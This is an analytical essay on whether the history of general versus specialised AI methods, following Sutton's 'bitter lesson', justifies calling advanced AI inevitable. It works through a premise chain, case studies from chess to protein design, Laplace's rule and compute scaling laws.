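# Whether past trends in AI methods justify treating advanced AI progress as inevitable

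## The claim and the steps it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as playing chess, transcribing speech or proving theorems. Since the 1950s, researchers have used two broad kinds of method. Specialised methods build experts' knowledge of a single problem into the program. A chess program of this kind, for instance, contains rules about pawn structure and king safety. General methods work across many problems and improve with more compute (the amount of computation used to train, run or experiment with an AI system). They include search, in which a program tries large numbers of possible moves or answers, and learning, in which a program adjusts itself using data or its own experience.

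As computers became cheaper, general AI methods repeatedly overtook specialised ones. Some people conclude from this history that AI will keep improving until it matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and that nobody can prevent this. Such advanced AI is often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote in 2021 that technological progress follows an exponential curve towards a future he called "unstoppable". The history of AI methods does not by itself establish that advanced AI is inevitable. That conclusion also depends on several other premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

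### What Sutton argued

The usual starting point is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay from March 2019 by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton (2019) makes four observations about seventy years of AI research. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying, but in the long run it levels off and even holds back further progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He calls the lesson bitter because the winning approach defeated the one researchers preferred.

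Sutton bases his claim on the falling cost of computation. He generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, into a continued exponential fall in the cost of each unit of computation. Most researchers, he says, work as if the computation available to them were constant, which would make building in human knowledge one of the only ways to improve performance. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it do better. Sutton allows that relying on human knowledge and relying on computation need not conflict, but argues that in practice they do, because time spent on one is taken from the other and because built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale. He therefore advises researchers to stop building in simple accounts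 of space, objects or other agents, since the world's complexity is endless, and to build in only the "meta-methods" with which a system can discover that complexity.

Sutton's lesson compares general methods with specialised ones, but a forecast of advanced AI requires comparing general methods with people. Let G(c) be the performance of the best general method with compute c, S(c) that of the best specialised method, and H the performance of people across most intellectual work. The lesson is that G(c) > S(c) beyond some amount of compute. For advanced AI to arrive by this route, G(c) ≥ H must hold at some c that developers reach. If general methods levelled off at 80% of H and specialised ones at 60%, the lesson would be true, but general methods would never produce advanced AI.

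Two of Sutton's remarks lean towards a forecast. He uses the word "inevitably" once, to say that massively more computation becomes available. He also writes that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily", which without the "seem" would be a good part of the inevitability argument. But Sutton gives no date for advanced AI and does not discuss whether it will arrive.

When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in *Richard Sutton* (2025) whether the lesson would still apply once AGI exists, Sutton called it an empirical observation about one seventy-year period and said it need not hold for the next seventy years. He was also unsure whether large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are an example of it, because they use massive computation but also learn a great deal of human knowledge from text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

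### What "inevitable" means

People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean any of four things: that AI will keep improving, that the improvement will reach advanced AI, that it will do so by a given date, or that no human choice could prevent it. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another. For example, higher test scores next year would confirm that AI is still improving, but not whether that improvement has a limit. A forecaster can expect advanced AI by 2030 but still believe people could prevent it, and so campaign for a treaty to stop it. Someone who thinks advanced AI is unstoppable may have no idea when it will come.

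The claim about human choice concerns inevitability in the full sense. An outcome is inevitable if it would happen under nearly any realistic course of events and decisions, which is a stronger condition than being likely. A wedding planned for Saturday is very likely to take place, but it isn't inevitable, because either partner could call it off.

In *Historical contingency*, the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem (1997) proposes that the more sensitive an event is to initial conditions, the more contingent and less necessary it is. To judge how necessary an outcome was, we can imagine changes to what came before and ask whether it would still have happened. Her account allows for tendencies in history without assuming that history has a goal, and it allows human action to make a difference without first settling the problem of free will.

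Inevitability is a separate matter from determinism. Bouterse (2016) points out in *Nature and history* that even if earlier events fix every later one, we can still ask whether the possible paths converge on one outcome or spread apart. The First World War was inevitable in this sense if it would have broken out even had Archduke Franz Ferdinand survived the attempt on his life in June 1914, but contingent, even in a deterministic world, if his survival would have averted it.

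The archduke's death also illustrates what makes an outcome insensitive. Bakaiev (2019), in *The (Im)possible Ways of History*, recounts that six assassins were assigned to kill him that day, and that Gavrilo Princip succeeded only after two others had failed. The killing did not depend on any one assassin, though it did depend on what all six needed, such as the visit to Sarajevo going ahead. Similarly, having many competing developers makes the arrival of advanced AI insensitive to the failure of one company, but much less so to the loss of something they all depend on, such as advanced chips. Bakaiev doubts that history contains any outcome so necessary that no earlier change would have altered it, which is a good reason to read "inevitable" as "under nearly any realistic course of events" rather than as absolute necessity.

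Accidents along the way do not by themselves make an outcome contingent. In her later work, Ben-Menahem prefers to speak of stability. Farr (2021), in *Review of Causation in Science*, explains that a system returns to a stable state after a small disturbance. Examples include eyes and wings, which evolution leads towards predictably through contingent processes. Someone who believes advanced AI is inevitable can therefore concede that particular laboratories and techniques succeeded by luck.

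Whether a claim of inevitability holds also depends on how one describes the outcome. *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* (Ben-Menahem 2016) acknowledges that judgements about what would have happened are sensitive to description, but holds that evidence can still confirm or disconfirm them. "Some machine, some day, matches people at most intellectual work" fits far more possible futures than "an American company's language model does so by 2030". A vaguer claim of inevitability is therefore safer, but it is also harder to test.

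"Inevitable" often carries an unstated condition too. In one sense that Kidd (2015) sets out for the philosophy of science, a correct result is inevitable if any other properly resourced and rigorous investigation of the same subject would have reached it. This sense assumes that someone investigates. One can believe that any long-running field of AI would discover the power of search and learning, and also that societies could decline to fund such a field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a conjecture with a similar condition. As worded in the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease. Anyone who says that no human choice could prevent advanced AI has to show that these efforts will continue.

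The economist Ludwig von Mises observed in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* (Mises Institute edition) that when historians call a past event inevitable, they mean one thing was bound to produce another unless a sufficiently powerful counteracting factor appeared. Historians can leave that condition unstated because the record can show whether such a factor appeared. But whether one will appear is a large part of the dispute over advanced AI.

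### Strong and weak claims

Fisher and Severini sort participants in the debate by what they expect and how sure they are. Their "transformationalists" believe that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and their "skeptics" doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is certain, while weak ones think it is probable.

Their example of the strong position is Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer who popularised the idea of a "Singularity", a point at which machines more intelligent than people transform human life beyond recognition. Vinge relied on three mechanisms: accelerating technological progress, an "intelligence explosion" in which intelligent machines build still more intelligent ones, and the human desire for competitive advantage. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) concludes that "we cannot prevent the Singularity",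 but adds that "we are the initiators", free to set the starting conditions and so make what follows less harmful. On Ben-Menahem's measure, he treats the Singularity's character, but not its arrival, as sensitive to human choices.

Vinge also believed that greater than human intelligence would appear within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily. It had not appeared when that period ended in 2023. The failed prediction is evidence against using a hardware trend to predict a date, but it does not refute his claim that nobody can prevent the Singularity, because that claim never depended on the date.

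Bostrom is the example of the weak position. Fisher and Severini read his 2009 paper as saying that humanity will reach a "posthuman" condition only if present technological trends continue indefinitely and superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human, proves feasible. Bostrom thinks both are likely but neither is guaranteed. Fisher and Severini suspect that weak claims still draw on strong ones. In 2014, Bostrom based his estimate of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century on surveys of experts. In the survey work they examine, about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and the response rate in the more recent survey was 31%. People who already took the prospect seriously were probably more inclined to answer. That is a fair reason to discount the estimate, though Fisher and Severini do not show how much this affected the results.

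The skeptics divide in a similar way. Weak skeptics, such as the forecaster Theodore Modis, think long-term technological change can be predicted and expect it to slow down. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think that nobody can usefully predict so far ahead. If Boden is right, we can't justifiably call advanced AI "inevitable", but her position doesn't support the view that it will not come.

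According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who thinks AGI is on the horizon must hold that non-biological intelligence is possible and that people could recognise it, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. The strong transformationalist must be certain of all this. The requirement of exponential progress seems too strict, because slower progress would also lead to advanced AI, only later, as long as it didn't stop first. The claim that advanced AI will come eventually therefore needs somewhat less support than they suggest, although the claim that it is certain needs as much as they say. Fisher and Severini add that belief in inevitability can help to bring AGI about, since competitors who expect it will race to build it first.

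### The inference as a chain of premises

Written out in full, the argument from the history of AI methods to inevitability runs as follows.

1. General methods that use a lot of compute have repeatedly overtaken specialised methods.
2. The reason for this will continue to operate: general methods keep improving as they get more compute.
3. Compute, and the research effort that puts it to use, will keep growing.
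4. The resulting improvement will reach advanced AI before it levels off.
5. No realistic set of human choices would prevent this.

Therefore, advanced AI is inevitable.

In his essay, Sutton argues for premises 1 and 2, assumes the cheaper computation in premise 3, and gives no argument for premises 4 or 5. People mostly defend premises 3 and 4 by extending past trends, so a general doubt about that practice weakens both. Predicting when advanced AI will arrive would also require knowing how fast compute will grow and how much of it advanced AI requires, which the premises don't specify.

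An argument of this form can have a doubtful conclusion even if each premise is plausible. The probability that all five premises hold is the product of each premise's probability given the ones before it. If each of these probabilities is 0.9, their product is about 0.59. To be 95% sure of the conjunction, one would have to be about 99% sure of every step. The equal values are only for illustration, since premise 1 is about the past and can be checked against the record, while premise 5 is about decisions that nobody has made yet.

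If a critic estimates the probability of each premise in isolation, rather than given the earlier ones, multiplying the results may give too low a figure. For example, if general methods keep improving with more compute, companies have a reason to buy more, so premise 3 is more probable given premise 2 than it is alone.

The figure of 0.59 is the probability that this argument succeeds, but its conclusion could also be true for other reasons. For example, even if premise 3 fails, advanced AI could come from a new algorithm that needs little compute. With the same values, the chance that at least one of the first four premises fails is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. If advanced AI would still be unavoidable in three out of ten of those cases, the total rises from 0.59 to about 0.69. Another technical route cannot make up for a failure of premise 5, because an outcome that people could realistically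 prevent is not inevitable, however probable it is.

Sutton also gives an argument that does not rely on the bitter lesson, so doubts about premises 1 to 3 do not affect it. He told Patel that "succession" to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable for four reasons: no government or organisation imposes a single view of how the world should go, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. But Sutton asserts without argument that researchers will succeed, and the lack of a world authority shows only that a collective decision to stop would be hard to reach. His argument needs premise 5 as much as the longer chain of premises does.

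## The record of general methods overtaking specialised ones

Sutton's four cases support premise 1, but the winning systems contained more human knowledge than his short descriptions suggest. General methods have often won later contests too, with some clear exceptions.

### Chess, Go, speech and vision

According to Sutton, most computer-chess researchers before 1997 worked on programs that drew on human understanding of the game. Such a program might use rules about good positions to pick out a few promising moves and ignore the rest. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, relied instead on searching about 200 million positions a second. Search is a general method, but Deep Blue could only play chess and contained a lot of chess knowledge. IBM's engineers designed its chips for the game, gave it roughly 8,000 features for judging positions, and had grandmasters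 prepare its opening moves.

Go has far more possible moves per turn than chess, and for decades search seemed hopeless. Programs of the 1980s and 1990s relied on hand-written patterns and rules about territory and played at amateur level. From 2006, programs improved by estimating a move's value from large numbers of random games played out after it. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks, which are programs containing many numerical settings that training adjusts. Its networks first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by self-play, in which a program plays against itself. A year later, AlphaGo Zero, given the rules of Go but no human games, surpassed the version that had beaten Lee within three days of training. This is the clearest of the four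 cases because DeepMind removed human knowledge from one family of programs and they became stronger, although it also changed the networks' design.

Speech recognition is a less clear case. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. In Sutton's account, hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states that produce sounds with certain probabilities, beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. But Harpy, the Carnegie Mellon system that met DARPA's goals in 1976, searched a network of states that its builders had compiled from a hand-written grammar and a list of pronunciations. Systems that learned their probabilities from recordings took over during the 1980s, but they still used pronunciation dictionaries that people had written. Around 2010, deep learning (training neural networks with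 many layers) began to displace hidden Markov models in turn, and some later systems learned to turn sound into text without a dictionary. The whole change took about forty years.

In computer vision, the specialised methods were procedures for summarising an image. One of them, SIFT, described small patches by the direction and strength of their edges. The turning point came in 2012 at ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) reports that the neural network AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, more than ten percentage points better than earlier models. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the system's five guesses. AlexNet learned its own features, but its designers built in convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in the image so the network can recognise a cat in any corner.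 Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks use convolution and certain invariances. These networks also learned from more than a million photographs that people had labelled.

All four winners used some human knowledge. The cases support the claim that, over time, the best systems relied less on hand-written knowledge and more on computation, but they do not show that a system with no built-in knowledge would have won at any stage.

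### Later head-to-head results

Sutton's cases compare research traditions over decades, while *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two OpenAI systems on the same six problems. The problems are from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students with a maximum score of 600.

The specialised system, o1-ioi, started from o1, a general language model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI trained it further on programming and built a selection procedure around it by hand. The procedure split each problem into subtasks and generated 10,000 programs for each. It then ran the programs on test inputs written by the model, grouped those with matching outputs, ranked the groups and submitted the best candidates, up to the contest's limit of 50 per problem. Engineers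 tuned the ranking on earlier contests. Competing live, o1-ioi scored 213 points, in the middle of the field. Choosing 50 submissions per problem at random would have scored 156 on average, so the hand-built selection added almost 60 points.

OpenAI later gave the problems to o3, a newer general model, without this procedure. It sampled 1,024 programs per problem from o3 and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. These submissions scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. On CodeForces, a site that rates programmers by their contest results, o1 reached 1673, o1-ioi with its full procedure reached 2214, and o3 reached 2724. During training, o3 had also learned to check its faster program against a slow, simple one that it wrote for comparison, which did part of what the engineers' procedure did.

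The two systems differed in more than their method, however. OpenAI trained o3 with much more computation than o1, and on fresher data. The result shows a newer general model beating an older one that had expert help, as Sutton would predict. A hand-built procedure might have improved o3 as well, but OpenAI did not report how o3 would have done with one.

Later contests suggest that it can. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports that an openly available general model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with an added procedure for generating and selecting programs. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chip company NVIDIA that scored 535.4 at the 2026 contest, where the best human contestant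 scored 498.27. The team trained a general model on worked solutions to contest problems and added a procedure that used feedback from each round of submissions to improve the next.

Ficek and colleagues also measured which parts of this specialisation mattered. On the 2025 problems, the feedback procedure raised the score of an earlier version of the model from 304 on a single attempt to 502. The last adjustments for the 2026 contest made no clear difference. Five later runs of the system with the standard procedure averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. On single attempts, contest training raised the smaller of the team's two models from 21.7% to 48.5% of the available points and the larger from 45.5% to 50.7%. But GLM-5.2, a stronger general model without that contest training, scored 66.0%. Specialisation helps someone who has to work with a given model, but a better general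 model can help more.

The evidence from mathematics is less direct. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, searches for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025) records that AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They received the problems already written in Lean and earned 28 points, a silver-medal score. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that language models working in ordinary language reached gold in 2025. The problems differed between the two years, and Google DeepMind had given its 2025 model a collection of worked solutions and some general hints. AlphaProof is also not a clear example of a specialised method, because it learned to prove theorems by reinforcement learning, which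 is itself a general method.

General models did not immediately overtake specialised systems in mathematics, either. *Diverse Inference and Verification* found that o1 answered only one of nine olympiad problems on its own, while a set of eight methods built around o1 answered six. The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* uses no formal prover or other outside tool, but its developers trained it specifically to write, check, grade and refine proofs.

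Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson* cites a reinforcement learning study in which general techniques for stabilising neural network training significantly outperformed improvements designed for reinforcement learning alone.

### Mixed and contrary cases

The most general method did not keep its lead in chess. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learned chess by self-play, won 155 games and lost six against Stockfish, a leading conventional program. At the time, Stockfish judged positions by rules its developers had written. In 2020 they added a small neural network for judging positions but kept their fast search, which uses many shortcuts suited to chess. This hybrid has won most of the leading computer championships since, ahead of programs that follow AlphaZero's design more closely. By early 2024, the developers had removed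 the hand-written rules. Learning thus replaced one specialised part of the program, but the search remained specialised and effective.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, won the field's main contest in 2020 using a good deal of built-in scientific knowledge. It compared each protein with related sequences from other organisms, because parts that change together in evolution often touch. Its network also included operations based on the fact that the distances between any three points must form a triangle. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, relied less on related sequences and dropped some of the built-in geometry, a change in the direction Sutton describes. But the breakthrough came from a learning system that experts had tailored to one problem.

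Results on animal sounds support both sides. In *Perch 2.0*, van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to identify 14,597 species, using about 1.5 million recordings that people had labelled. They also tried several forms of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled recordings, for instance by filling in missing parts. These methods did not consistently beat training on labels, though Sutton's lesson might lead one to expect them to do better. On BirdSet, a set of bird-recognition tests, Perch 2.0 scored 0.908 on the team's preferred measure, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A self-supervised rival, BirdMAE-L, scored 0.886 but was slightly ahead on another measure.

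Van Merriënboer and colleagues suggest several reasons why training on labelled recordings worked better than self-supervised learning. Labels for animal sounds are plentiful and detailed, since even closely related species have different labels. There are also few recordings by the standards of self-supervised learning. One strong self-supervised vision model learned from 142 million images, about a hundred times as many examples. More data could reverse the result, but for now the winning method depends on people who can identify species by ear.

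Perch 2.0 also provides evidence for Sutton's argument. The previous version needed a hand-designed rule to find the part of each recording with the strongest signal, whereas the new one did just as well with parts chosen at random. It outperformed specialised marine models despite having almost no marine training data, and *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks* (Burns, Harrell and colleagues, 2025) reports that it outperformed the alternatives on most underwater tasks. But *Decoding Insect Song* (2026) reports that PULSE, a classifier built for grasshoppers, crickets and their relatives, beat Perch 2.0 on field recordings, both with and without labels from the new site.

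Protein design is a more recent test, where general language models have only just begun to compete with specialised programs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented designs that the company's models had produced by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates for testing. Of 322 candidates, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%, though partly for other targets.

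The general models did better against specialised ones in computer tests. MotifBench tests the design of proteins around a specified structural feature. The same news report says an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs and RFdiffusion with 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), adds that GPT-6.2 scored 93% at predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, against 50% for the specialised program DiffDock-L. The general models were weak at AlphaFold's task, predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, and they may have memorised the answers to some benchmark problems.

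General and specialised systems can also work together. In August 2026 Anthropic published a protein-design campaign that its general model, Claude, ran by choosing and operating existing specialised programs. Vonk (2026) reports in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* that 354 of 1,320 designs, or about 27%, attached to their targets, and that designs succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. The specialised programs still did the work experts had built them to do.

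### Twenty years of vision papers

Yousefi and Collins tried to measure how far computer vision has moved towards general methods. For each year from 2005 to 2024, they drew about 200 papers at random from CVPR, a leading conference in the field. Three language models read each paper's title and abstract and gave it five scores from 0 to 10 for how far it favoured learning over hand engineering, search over rules of thumb, methods that improve with computation, general over specific methods, and fundamental principles over imitation of the human mind. The models agreed moderately well on the first four scores, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.69 (1 is perfect agreement), but the correlation for fundamental principles was only 0.18.

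Scores for learning and for improvement with computation rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. The score for search did not rise in the same way. Yousefi and Collins also tested whether papers with a higher total score had more citations than others from the same year. For 2015, the total score accounted for 17% of the variation in the logarithm of citations, and each additional point was associated with about 15% more citations (the fitted coefficient was 0.141, and e^0.141 ≈ 1.15). They conclude that agreement with the bitter lesson became more predictive of citations over time. But their yearly figures look more like a peak than a steady rise, since the total score accounted for 13% of the variation in 2017, 0.2% in 2021 and 9% in 2024.

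The study shows what vision researchers wrote about and cited, but it did not compare how well the methods worked, and citations can follow fashion as well as performance. Yousefi and Collins acknowledge that no human experts checked the scores. The language models may also have recognised famous papers and scored them with hindsight, which would strengthen the measured link between scores and citations. The result for search is particularly hard to interpret because the scoring instructions counted gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, as a form of search. Almost any deep-learning paper could therefore have earned a high score. The study is reasonable evidence that the field changed direction, but it is not an additional case because that change is already the fourth of Sutton's cases.

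### Where the human knowledge went

About a week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* that learning systems still rely on human ingenuity, only in different places. People designed convolution so that a network need not learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. They also design the networks and training procedures, and they put knowledge into the labels of enormous training sets. In one of Brooks's examples, a network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake people don't make because they know that stop signs are red. Collecting and labelling enough images to teach a network about colour would, he argues, build in human knowledge just as much as programming it directly. He adds that any comparison should count everything a method uses, including data, money and energy.

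Brooks is right on the facts, since convolution was part of the winning vision systems and Perch 2.0 depends on expert labels. But some kinds of human work are far more reusable than others. Convolution helps with nearly every kind of image, while a rule about stop signs helps only with stop signs. A commenter on Brooks's post thought both he and Sutton were right, and suggested that built-in knowledge should rule out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones. This largely reconciles Brooks with Sutton's comparison of methods, but the inevitability argument still has a problem. If past breakthroughs needed new human ideas as well as cheaper computation, cheaper computation alone may not produce the next one.

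Sutton himself told Patel in 2025 that he doubted whether language models belong in the record, because they absorb so much human knowledge from text. If they don't, o3's result and the mathematics medals are weaker support for his lesson. One answer is that a general learning method extracted this knowledge, rather than people writing it into the models by hand. OpenAI also attributes much of o3's advantage to reinforcement learning, the kind of learning Sutton favours. But AlphaGo also extracted knowledge from human games, and AlphaGo Zero became stronger without them. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. If they do, language models will have been adopted and then replaced, as hidden Markov models were. That would be another case supporting his lesson, but forecasts based on language models would have followed the wrong method.

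In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) accept the bitter lesson but argue that a general method doesn't have to produce a general system. As computation grows, they argue, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. A system has to divide its limited capacity among its tasks, and training on unrelated tasks can worsen its performance on each. AlphaFold is their main example. GPT-4b micro may be a better one, because less of its design is specific to biology. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences* describes it as a model trained on protein data that improved predictably with more data and greater size, much as language models do.

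Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem covers all conceivable problems, including those with no pattern to learn, so it gives little reason to doubt that one system can do well on the much smaller set people care about. They concede that a general system might match a specialist by developing specialised parts inside itself. GPT-6.2's result with small molecules suggests that a general system can sometimes outperform a specialist in the specialist's own field, though PULSE's success with insect sounds supports Goldfeder and colleagues' position.

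If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, general methods could continue to overtake specialised ones while the best system for each kind of work remains a specialised system. That would not rule out advanced AI, because developers could combine many specialised systems into a larger one, as they recommend. But developers would still have to build each system and make them work together, and success in one field would be weaker evidence of success in the next.

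### How much the list of wins can prove

Methods are easier to label as general after a contest than before it. Deep Blue counts as a win for general methods because it relied on search, but a critic could equally have called it specialised because it used purpose-built chess chips. In computer vision, where the outcome is still open, researchers disagree about the labels. Vincent Sitzmann argued that three-dimensional representations are hand-crafted, and so are the kind of thing the bitter lesson warns against. *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a reply from a laboratory at Brown University, counters that three-dimensional shape is a physical property that people can measure, for example with a CT scanner. Whichever approach wins, its supporters will be able to cite the bitter lesson, so a fair test would require both sides to agree on the labels first.

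The list may also leave out failures. Sutton chose some of the most prominent examples, which is reasonable in a short essay, but they are not a representative sample. General methods have sometimes lost to specialised ones. The General Problem Solver, a program from the late 1950s, applied one search procedure to many kinds of puzzle, but realistic problems had too many possibilities to search. In the 1970s and 1980s, programs containing rules from human experts proved more useful in fields such as chemistry and medicine. Defenders of the lesson can reply, perhaps correctly, that computers were too slow at the time and that general methods won in the end. But unless they attach a deadline to the claim, they can dismiss any defeat as temporary.

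Finally, the four cases share causes. All benefited from the same fall in the price of computing. Speech recognition and vision changed within a few years of each other, largely because researchers had learned to train deep networks on graphics chips, and AlphaGo used convolutional networks like those that had succeeded in vision. In all four fields, developers could also score a program's answers cheaply and clearly. The cases are therefore weaker evidence about fields where good feedback is slow or expensive.

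A rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much these problems matter. Suppose that a general method has the same unknown probability p of winning every contest, that the contests are independent given p, and that before seeing any results we consider every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After s wins in n contests, the probability of a win in the next is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For an unbroken run of wins, the calculation is

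∫₀¹ pⁿ⁺¹ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

Four wins in four contests give 5/6, or about 0.83, and twenty in twenty give 21/22, or about 0.95. Both figures assume that the cases are comparable and independent. If shared causes mean that Sutton's four cases count as only two independent ones, the result falls to 3/4. If the list omits four defeats, there are four wins in eight contests and the result is 1/2. The result is also 1/2 if the person who made the list would have included four wins and no defeats whatever the value of p, because the list would then provide no information about p.

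Even without these corrections, general methods are much more likely to win the next contest than to win every contest in a long series. On Laplace's assumptions, the probability that they win all of the next k contests after winning the first n is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). After four wins in four, the probability of winning all of the next ten is 5/15, or one in three. After twenty in twenty, it is 21/31, or about 0.68. Advanced AI would not require general methods to win every time, since specialised ones could fill some of the gaps. But someone who infers from four fields that general methods will win in all the others is predicting something much less probable than a fifth win.

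## Why general methods gain from more computation, and when they do not

Past wins by general methods are better evidence about future contests if we know why they happened. The usual explanation starts from inductive bias, which is any assumption built into a method that narrows the solutions it considers. Good assumptions reduce what a method must learn from data, so a specialised method, which has many, starts ahead. But most such assumptions are only roughly true. Where they are false, more compute can't correct them, and the method's error stops falling. A general method has more to learn than a specialised one, but fewer false assumptions built in.

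*Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (Walton, 2025) gives an example from computer vision. Convolutional networks exploit the fact that neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually related. In a QR code, knowing one square does little to help predict the next, so the same assumption hinders them. A more flexible network that learns which parts of an image to relate can handle both.

### How error falls with compute

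A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's error to its size, data or compute. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, note that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on laws with compute as the only variable to predict their largest training runs. The usual form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a),

where L is the error, C is the compute used in training, and A and a are positive numbers fitted to smaller runs. E is the irreducible error, which remains however large C becomes.

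For a language model, L measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). E is above zero because even a perfect model could not predict every token with certainty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts E at 1.9. A model with that loss would give the correct token a typical probability of e^(−1.9), or about 0.15. The paper's fitted exponent a was 0.093, and the other studies it uses for comparison found values between 0.092 and 0.154.

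These exponents are small. With a = 0.1, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the reducible error (the part above E), and halving that error takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the compute. Steady progress therefore requires exponential growth in compute. If compute doubles every six months, the reducible error halves every five years.

More detailed laws separate the number of parameters N (a network's adjustable settings) from the number of training tokens D. Videau and colleagues propose

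L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

Setting k = 1 gives the "Chinchilla" law that most researchers have used since 2022. On three test runs about ten times larger than any used for fitting, the Chinchilla law was off by 5.2% on average and the new law by 0.7%. But on a second set of large runs, their errors were about equal (2.5% and 2.3%). *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that the power-law form may be an artefact of how researchers fit the curves.

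Reinforcement learning seems to follow a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that an S-curve fitted a language model's success rate better than a power law did. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives it, the formula is

r(C) = r₀ + (r_max − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where r₀ is the success rate before this training, r_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A success rate has to level off somewhere, since it can't exceed 100%, but r_max can be well below that. The ceiling applies to one model and one training procedure. In the same study, which used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, a larger model matched and then passed a smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A developer who reaches a ceiling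 can therefore often raise it, but only by changing something other than the amount of training.

### When the curves cross

Suppose that a specialised method has a fixed error rate of 15%, and that a general method has an error rate of C^(−0.1), where C is compute relative to today. Today C = 1, so the general method has an error rate of 100%. It catches up when C^(−0.1) = 0.15, which gives C = 0.15^(−10), or about 170 million. Reaching that level takes about 27 doublings, or roughly 14 years if compute doubles every six months and 55 years if it doubles every two years.

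The date is very sensitive to the exponent and to the irreducible error, as the other rows of this table show.

| General method's error | Compute needed to catch up | Years, doubling every 6 months | Years, doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| C^(−0.1) | 170 million times today's | 14 | 55 |
| C^(−0.15) | 310,000 times | 9 | 37 |
| 0.10 + 0.90·C^(−0.1) | 3.6 trillion times | 21 | 83 |
| 0.15 + 0.85·C^(−0.1) | never catches up | – | – |

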